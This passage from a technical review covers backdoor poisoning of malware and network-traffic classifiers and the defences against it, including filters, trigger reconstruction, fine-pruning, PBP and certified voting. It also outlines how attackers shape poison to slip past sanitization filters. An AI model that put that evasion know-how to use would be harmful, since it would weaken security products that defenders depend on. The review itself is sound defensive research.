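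On EMBER, Nested Training raised the share of triggered malware that the detector caught from 3.4% to 93.2%. But an unpoisoned model caught only 3.6% of the same malware, so the trigger was mostly evading detection without any poisoning, as Tian and colleagues found with their rebuilt combined triggers. The experiment shows that the ensemble resists this pattern, but gives little evidence of how well it finds poisoned records. Severi and colleagues add in the 2024 study that Nested Training takes a lot of computation and makes the model less accurate.

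Yudin and colleagues use noise to address a related problem, how to tell poison from drift when choosing records for retraining. They add random noise of increasing strength to a record and measure how much the output of an already poisoned model changes. They expect the output to change most for triggered malware, because noise that damages the trigger lets the model recognize the malware. It should change less for drifted records and least for familiar ones. Their preliminary results on network traffic and Android apps support this.

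The same test may be less useful for finding the altered files in a clean-label attack. These files are harmless with or without the trigger, so damaging the trigger is less likely to change the model's verdict.

### Finding the trigger itself

MDR, a method that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, developed for malware datasets, tries to reconstruct the trigger and then removes every file that contains it. It proceeds as follows:

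1. Remove features that hardly vary, train a surrogate model, and calculate SHAP values.
2. For each file, list the feature-value pairs that push the verdict strongly towards benign.
3. Count how many of these pairs each two files share, and divide the files into communities that share many.
4. Take the pairs that hold each community together and insert them into malware records. The community whose pairs make malware look most benign is the suspect.
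5. Compare how often each combination of pairs occurs inside and outside the suspect community. The combination with the highest ratio is the presumed trigger.

Suppose a suspect community has 500 files. The combination "3 sections and linker version 9" occurs in 450 of them and in 9,000 files outside the community, which gives a ratio of 0.05. The combination "3 sections and 17 web addresses" occurs in 480 of the community's files and in 4 files outside it, which gives a ratio of 120. MDR would remove all 484 files with the second combination.

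*Make Data Reliable* reports that this method removed more than 99% of the altered files in two datasets and mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the clean files. The other filters for malware files all removed a much larger share of clean files. The method also identifies the trigger, so analysts can search for malware that already uses it.

The method depends on exact matches, which suits files better than aggregated network traffic. For example, two triggered windows with 9,000 and 9,140 bytes would share no pair. An attacker could also vary the values in files on purpose. If hundreds of real files matched the trigger, the ratio would fall and the removals would be less precise. The 2024 clustering study does not compare its results with MDR's, so it is unclear which method works better on the same attack.

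### Newer filters, and attackers who know the filter

Recent filters for neural networks flag records with a low loss early in training, because a network often learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise ordinary records. The 2024 clustering defence uses loss in the opposite way, but the two rules are compatible. In that defence, the model has not yet trained on the suspect records and so has not learned the trigger, whereas in the newer filters the model trains on all the data and quickly learns the trigger as a shortcut.

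Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that a fixed loss threshold is too crude for finding poisoned records. Their filter, HARVEY, learns to recognise the poisoned records instead of the clean ones, because a network learns a backdoor more easily than it learns from clean records. They report that HARVEY removes backdoors almost perfectly, with a negligible loss of accuracy.

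This rule may work less well against clean-label attacks on malware detectors. An ordinary harmless program already has a low loss without the trigger, so adding the trigger hardly makes it stand out. The rule could work better against malware-like carriers, which would have a high loss until the model learned the trigger. Those carriers make the strongest attacks, so the attacker would have to choose between a stronger attack and one that is harder to detect.

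A bigger uncertainty is how well any filter works against an attacker who has planned for it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh and Steinhardt (2018) placed poisoned records close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal to some anomaly detectors. They also searched for the most damaging records that would still pass the filters. With 3% poisoned data, a spam detector's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%. The attacks got past filters based on nearest neighbours, training loss and the main directions of variation in the data.

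Those attacks reduced the models' overall accuracy and did not plant backdoors. Placing records close together would also make them easier to find with density clustering, so a defender who combines filters could force the attacker to compromise. But a backdoor is easier for the attacker because it needs to change only a small region of feature space. Neither Utomo and colleagues nor the 2024 clustering study optimised the poison against the filter being tested. The combined strategy predates both studies and evaded Isolation Forest by copying real files.

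## What can be done when filtering misses the poison?

A company that suspects its trained detector has been poisoned can look for a backdoor in the model and try to remove it. It can also train and run its models in ways that limit how much damage a few bad records can do. Most methods for finding and removing backdoors come from research on neural networks, and several of them do not work on decision trees.

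### Searching for the trigger one feature at a time

Spelter and colleagues start their diagnosis with a set of attack flows. For each feature, they look for the smallest change that makes the model classify most of these flows (for example, 80%) as benign. They try adding the same amount to the feature in every flow, overwriting it with a fixed value, and replacing it with values drawn from benign flows, which covers an attacker who imitates ordinary traffic. For each feature, the search produces the smallest change that worked and the highest success rate.

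These numbers are misleading on their own, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In the model where the backdoor feature ranked only 21st, that feature was the backward packet rate, the number of packets per second in the reply direction. Activating the backdoor took a change of 4.0 on the normalised scale, while changes of 0.48 to 0.93 in four timing features got 80% of the attack flows past the model. A trigger value may be far from the usual values, so the search has to make a large change to reach it.

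The trusted model that Spelter and colleagues use for comparison has the same architecture. They train it on a small set of trusted records by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of another. They then run the same search on both models. For feature $i$, write $d_i$ for the difference between the models in the smallest change that worked, and $a_i$ for the difference in the highest success rate. They divide each by the largest such difference for any feature, so both lie between 0 and 1, and compute

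$$\text{score}_i = \frac{d_i + a_i + \sqrt{d_i^2 + a_i^2}}{3}.$$

When flow duration was the backdoor feature, it had the largest difference in the first measure, so $d_i = 1$. Its success rate differed by 0.1625, and the largest difference for any feature was 0.185, so $a_i = 0.1625/0.185 \approx 0.88$. This gives a score of 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.14.

| Backdoor feature | Rank | Score | Highest score of any other feature |
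|---|---|---|---|
| Flow duration | 1 | 1.070 | 0.667 |
| Backward packet rate | 1 | 0.986 | Not given |
| Total gap time, backward direction | 2 | 0.889 | 0.914 |

The comparison moved the backward packet rate from 21st place to first. Spelter and colleagues describe the separation as unambiguous in all their scenarios, but in the third model an unpoisoned feature, again the backward packet rate, ranked above the poisoned one. In real traffic, this rate depends closely on the gaps between packets. An analyst who checked the top few features would still have found the poisoned one.

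The score can't show whether a model is poisoned, because the feature with the largest difference always scores at least 0.67, even if both models are clean and differ only by chance. An operator would need to know how much clean models normally differ, which Spelter and colleagues do not report.

### Triggers that span several features

A search that changes one feature at a time can miss a trigger made of several. Suppose a model gives an attack flow log-odds of +6 of being malicious. A two-feature trigger lowers this by 8, but either feature alone lowers it by only 1. Changing just one leaves the log-odds at +5, which is still a probability of over 99% that the flow is malicious. In a decision tree, half the trigger may have no effect, because the flow never reaches the poisoned leaf.

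Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several features may weaken the signal from each. The comparison with the second model helps only if individual features still leave a measurable trace. Spelter and colleagues planted two-feature backdoors, some of which were among the most effective in the study, but they give no rankings for them.

Testing combinations of features quickly becomes impractical. Eighty features form 3,160 pairs, and EMBER's 2,351 features form about 2.8 million. Even if a defender tests only the 17 features that an attacker can set on arbitrary Windows programs, with five candidate values for each and the option of leaving it unchanged, there are about 17 trillion combinations. If the training data are available, it is more practical to look for suspicious combinations that occur in them, as the filter MDR does.

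Neural Cleanse, a method from image recognition, avoids trying every combination by adjusting all inputs together until it finds a small pattern that moves most samples into one class. Spelter and colleagues found that this did not transfer directly to intrusion detection, because flow features differ so much in scale and meaning that adjusting them all together is unstable, so they searched single features instead. Severi and colleagues note in the 2024 clustering study that such methods also need more detailed labels than "benign" and "malicious", since they look for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach from the others.

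MNTD, an inspection method that uses a second model to judge whether a network contains a backdoor, did little better than guessing on the family-specific attack by Yang and colleagues. Its AUC is the probability that it rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) cites an AUC below 0.557 for that attack and up to 0.919 for the attack by Severi and colleagues.

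### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest way to repair a neural network is fine-tuning, or continuing its training on a small clean dataset. The model might forget the backdoor because the new data don't reinforce it, but they also contain no malware with the trigger to correct it. The model already classifies most of these records correctly, so fine-tuning may barely change the weights that produce the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues observed that models often return to the backdoored behaviour even when the fine-tuning data are entirely clean.

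Pruning removes the neurons, or computing units, that respond to the trigger. After identifying a likely trigger, Spelter and colleagues compare each neuron's output on clean inputs and on inputs with the trigger. They set the weights of the most affected neurons to zero, step by step, until the attack's success rate falls below a chosen level. Then they fine-tune the network on new clean data to repair the damage. This combination is called fine-pruning, and it had the following effect on the backdoor for brute-force traffic:

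| Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

Performance on ordinary traffic stayed about the same. Pruning did worse at 0.005%, the lowest rate at which the backdoor always worked. Spelter and colleagues do not explain why, and because there is only one figure for each rate, the difference could be variation between training runs.

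The flow study's other suggested repair is to remove or correct the training records that contain the trigger and then train a new model. The study gives no results for this, but cites earlier work on packet data in which performance on triggered inputs recovered by up to 99% once the defender had identified the trigger. With either repair, if the search for the trigger points to the wrong feature, the defender will prune the wrong neurons or delete the wrong records.

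### Selective amnesia

Selective amnesia can remove a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender first trains the network on clean records with deliberately wrong labels, until the network loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its normal task. Training it on correctly labelled clean records then restores that ability but not the backdoor, since none of these records contain the trigger.

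Severi and colleagues tested this on a neural network trained on CTU-13 botnet traffic. They had to adapt the method, which was built for image classifiers with many classes. With only two classes, the wrong label is always the opposite one, so the labels in the first stage are not really random.

The result depended heavily on the amount of clean data. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough to stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and with 10% it fell further, but the attack still sometimes worked. For a training set of a million windows, 5% means checking 50,000. Severi and colleagues note that checking security data takes expert analysis and costs far more than checking images or text.

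### Purifying a malware classifier after training

*PBP* presents itself as the first method for removing backdoors from malware classifiers after training. It is meant for a company that has bought or downloaded a neural network and cannot see the full training data. The company does not know the trigger but has a small clean dataset. The method looks for weights that help to produce the backdoor and pushes them in the opposite direction:

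1. Train a new network on the clean data. At each layer that normalises its inputs, also push the mean and variance of the new network's signals towards those of the suspect network.
2. Find the weights that receive the strongest updates during this training, and mark them as suspect.
3. Add random noise to all the weights of the original network.
4. Fine-tune the original network on the clean data, alternating normal updates with updates that move the suspect weights in the opposite direction.

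The first step works because the poisoned records influenced the suspect network's internal signals. The new network has to imitate those signals, and the weights that change most are likely involved in the backdoor. The noise in the third step moves the original network away from its backdoored state, so fine-tuning has to change it substantially. The normal updates in the fourth step keep the reversed ones from ruining the network's performance on ordinary files.

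Nguyen and colleagues tested this on EMBER with the combined strategy, and on Android apps with the family-specific attack, which protected the Kuguo malware family. The clean dataset was a tenth the size of the training data.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy before | Accuracy after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99% | 99% | 18% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
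| EMBER | 1% | 99% | 100% | 15% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android | 0.5% | 83% | 82% | 4% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android | 1% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android | 5% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Four other fine-tuning variants also failed on EMBER. On the Android data, some of them removed the backdoor almost completely at higher poisoning rates, but not at 0.5%.

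The EMBER result is hard to interpret as the removal of a backdoor. As in Tian and colleagues' test of combined triggers, a clean network already misclassified most of the malware with the trigger, in this case almost 90%. PBP reduced the attack's success rate to 15–18%, far below the clean network's level, so it must have made the network more likely to label files as malware in general, as well as undoing the effect of the poison.

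The purified network loses some accuracy, and Nguyen and colleagues explain that it flags more harmless files. On EMBER, where half the test files are harmless, a 2.4-point loss of accuracy would raise the false positive rate by 4.8 percentage points if every additional error were a false alarm. On a computer with 100,000 harmless files, that would mean 4,800 extra false alarms.

Twenty more rounds of ordinary training on the clean data recovered some of the accuracy on the Android apps. At 0.5% poisoning, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, while the attack success rate rose only from 4% to 6%. At higher poisoning rates, accuracy improved by less than a percentage point, and the attack weakened further.

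### How much clean data, and what kind?

*PBP* reports in its summary that clean data equal to 1% of the training set can reduce attack success from 100% to almost 0%. This claim is based on the Android attack, where 1% was 983 apps. Results varied more between runs when the clean dataset was small. The clean dataset did not need to contain every malware family or match the class balance of the original training set, and it could include clean records from that set.

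Nguyen and colleagues suggest collecting the files for fine-tuning from public archives such as MalwareBazaar and VirusShare. But these archives hold malware, and the defender also needs harmless files from a trustworthy source. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the fine-tuning data are clean and leave the study of poisoned fine-tuning data to later work.

The source of the clean data used for repair also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven repair methods on image classifiers, using clean datasets of the same size from different sources. Clean images from the original training data preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place. Artificially generated images and images from other collections could help remove the backdoor, but they also made the model worse at its normal task. Methods based on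 fine-tuning were the most sensitive to the source of the data.

A vendor of malware detectors could face the same trade-off. Programs from well-known publishers are relatively easy to trust, but a detector repaired with only those programs might start to flag unusual in-house software.

### What works on decision trees?

Pruning neurons, selective amnesia and PBP do not apply to LightGBM or random forests, which have no neurons to prune or weights to adjust gradually. Severi and colleagues tested selective amnesia only on their neural network because fine-tuning is not well defined for tree models. A defender can add new trees to a gradient boosting model, but the old trees remain, including any that test for the trigger.

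The search by Spelter and colleagues should work on tree models in principle, since it needs only the model's verdicts and a trusted model for comparison. They expect it to generalise but tested it on only one kind of neural network. If the search identifies the trigger, the defender can remove the matching records and retrain. Severi and colleagues note that security models are usually small and take relatively little compute to retrain. For tree models, finding the poisoned records is harder than removing them and retraining.

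### Letting many models vote

Some training methods come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that a particular verdict cannot change unless the attacker alters more than a certain number of training records. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes voting as the most popular way to get one. Other methods include differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the trained model.

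*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training records into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new sample. A hash of each record determines its group, so adding a record cannot move the others to different groups. Each inserted record therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote per sample.

Suppose 250 models vote on a file, with 180 for "malicious" and 70 for "benign". In the worst case, every inserted record goes to a different model and changes its vote from malicious to benign:

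| Inserted records | Votes for malicious | Votes for benign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 70 | Malicious |
| 54 | 126 | 124 | Malicious |
| 55 | 125 | 125 | Tie |
| 56 | 124 | 126 | Benign |

The verdict survives 54 inserted records if a tie counts as benign, and 55 if it counts as malicious. In general, with $n_1$ votes for malicious and $n_0$ for benign, it survives

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_0 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

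insertions, where $t$ is 1 if a tie counts as benign and 0 if it counts as malicious. The brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes the record from one group and may add the new version to another. The verdict in the example would therefore survive only 27 altered records.

The proof requires that the models share nothing that a record can influence. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random numbers used in training. They also had to correct existing code that rescaled every group using averages from the whole training set. Malware and log detectors could easily have the same flaw. For example, if the operator calculates word weights from all the logs before dividing them into groups, a single inserted record could affect every model.

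#### What the guarantee covers

The proof also applies to backdoors, but it depends on how unpoisoned models would vote on malware that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this as an assumption that the trigger does not succeed without poisoning. If the trigger already evades most unpoisoned models, as the combined trigger did on EMBER, the vote gives no protection.

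*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) addresses this gap. It also trains networks on separate groups of records, but then applies existing methods for proving that a network's verdict withstands changes to its input, so it covers changes to the malware as well as to the training data. *BagFlip*, by the same researchers, also offers guarantees against backdoors. They evaluated both methods on malware data and images.

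The company doesn't know the trigger, so it can't calculate in advance how the models would classify malware that contains it. But once a new file has been classified as benign, the company can use the same guarantee to calculate how many inserted records it would have taken to change the verdict from malicious. If 200 of the 250 models classify the file as benign and 50 as malicious, and ties count as benign, it would have taken at least 76. The company could send files with a narrower benign majority to a sandbox or an analyst.

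#### Is 54 records enough?

A guarantee of 54 records would cover some attacks. The 30 files that Tian and colleagues used against a neural network could change at most 30 of the 250 votes, so voting could protect against poison that clustering filters may miss.

But 1% poisoning of EMBER means 6,000 files, more than a hundred times the guaranteed number. To survive that many insertions, even a unanimous vote would need about 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 files. With 250 models, each would train on about 2,400 files, and about 24 of those, still 1%, would be poisoned. If an attack depends on the share of poisoned files, every model could learn the backdoor and the vote would not help.

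The main cost is accuracy, because each model sees so little data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 training images in ten classes:

| Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test verdicts survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None, since the vote is wrong on more than half |

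Using more models raises the maximum number of changes to the training data that a verdict can be guaranteed to survive, which is half the number of models. On CIFAR-10, however, adding models made each one so inaccurate that the votes were closer and the typical guarantee shrank. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, 1,200 models reached 96% accuracy, and half the verdicts could survive 448 changes.

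A vendor could keep false alarms low by requiring more than a simple majority of votes, but this weakens the guarantee. If an alarm needs at least 150 of the 250 votes, the malicious verdict in the example holds against only 30 insertions instead of 54. Severi and colleagues consider the loss of performance from certified defences too large for security products, which have strict limits on false positives. They add that malicious samples are often too scarce to divide among many models. If a network dataset has 5,000 malicious windows, each of the 250 models gets only 20.

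Later work has improved the guarantee only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each group of records in several models, so each model has more data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that much larger improvements may be impossible. If its conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. To improve the guarantee much further, malware detectors would then need models that learn from fewer examples.

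*CBD* (2023) presents a certified method for detecting backdoors in trained neural networks and argues that it complements guarantees made during training. Weak backdoors, such as those planted with very little poison, are easier to defeat during training, while strong ones are easier to detect afterwards because the network responds reliably to the trigger.

### Going back to an earlier model

If analysts discover malware with a trigger, the company can restore a model that it trained before the poison arrived. This requires saving old models and a list of the records used to train each one, so that analysts can search those records for the trigger and see when it first appeared.

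Suppose the company retrains every month. It discovers a trigger in September, and the first matching record dates from March. The February model should be free of the backdoor, but it is seven months old and will miss much of the newer malware. The company could run it alongside the current model and raise an alarm if either flags a file. The old model would catch some of the triggered malware and the current model would catch the newer families, though the company would also get the false alarms of both. It could stop using the February model once it had removed the poisoned records and retrained.

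Old models can also help find a backdoor that nobody has noticed. After retraining, an analyst can collect the malicious files that the old model catches and the new one misses, then group them by similarity. If the files with the trigger share an unusual combination of feature values, the analyst might notice them. Just counting the changed verdicts is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Suppose 10,000 new malicious files arrive in a week, and the new model misses 200 that the old one catches, for ordinary reasons. Ten more files with the trigger would raise this to 210, which could easily be chance.

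In the search by Spelter and colleagues, the company could also replace the distilled model with last month's model. The search would then show only what changed during the month, so it could miss a backdoor that was already in last month's model or one that an attacker planted gradually over several months. The company would therefore also need a much older model as a fixed reference, which would bring the same problem of drift as in anomaly detectors.

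### Independent layers of detection

A second detector helps only if the same poison does not affect both. Training a neural network alongside LightGBM on the same files is not enough, because a trigger designed using one model can also work on the other. A sandbox is more independent because it observes what the malware does, which the trigger does not change. Hand-written rules aren't learned from the training data, so poisoning it does not affect them.

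Suppose a backdoor hides half of the triggered malware from the file classifier, and a behavioural detector catches 80% of triggered malware. If the two detectors fail independently, only 10% evades both. Their failures might not be independent if the company saves labour by using the file classifier's verdicts to label the behavioural detector's training data, because the behavioural detector could then learn to miss the same malware.
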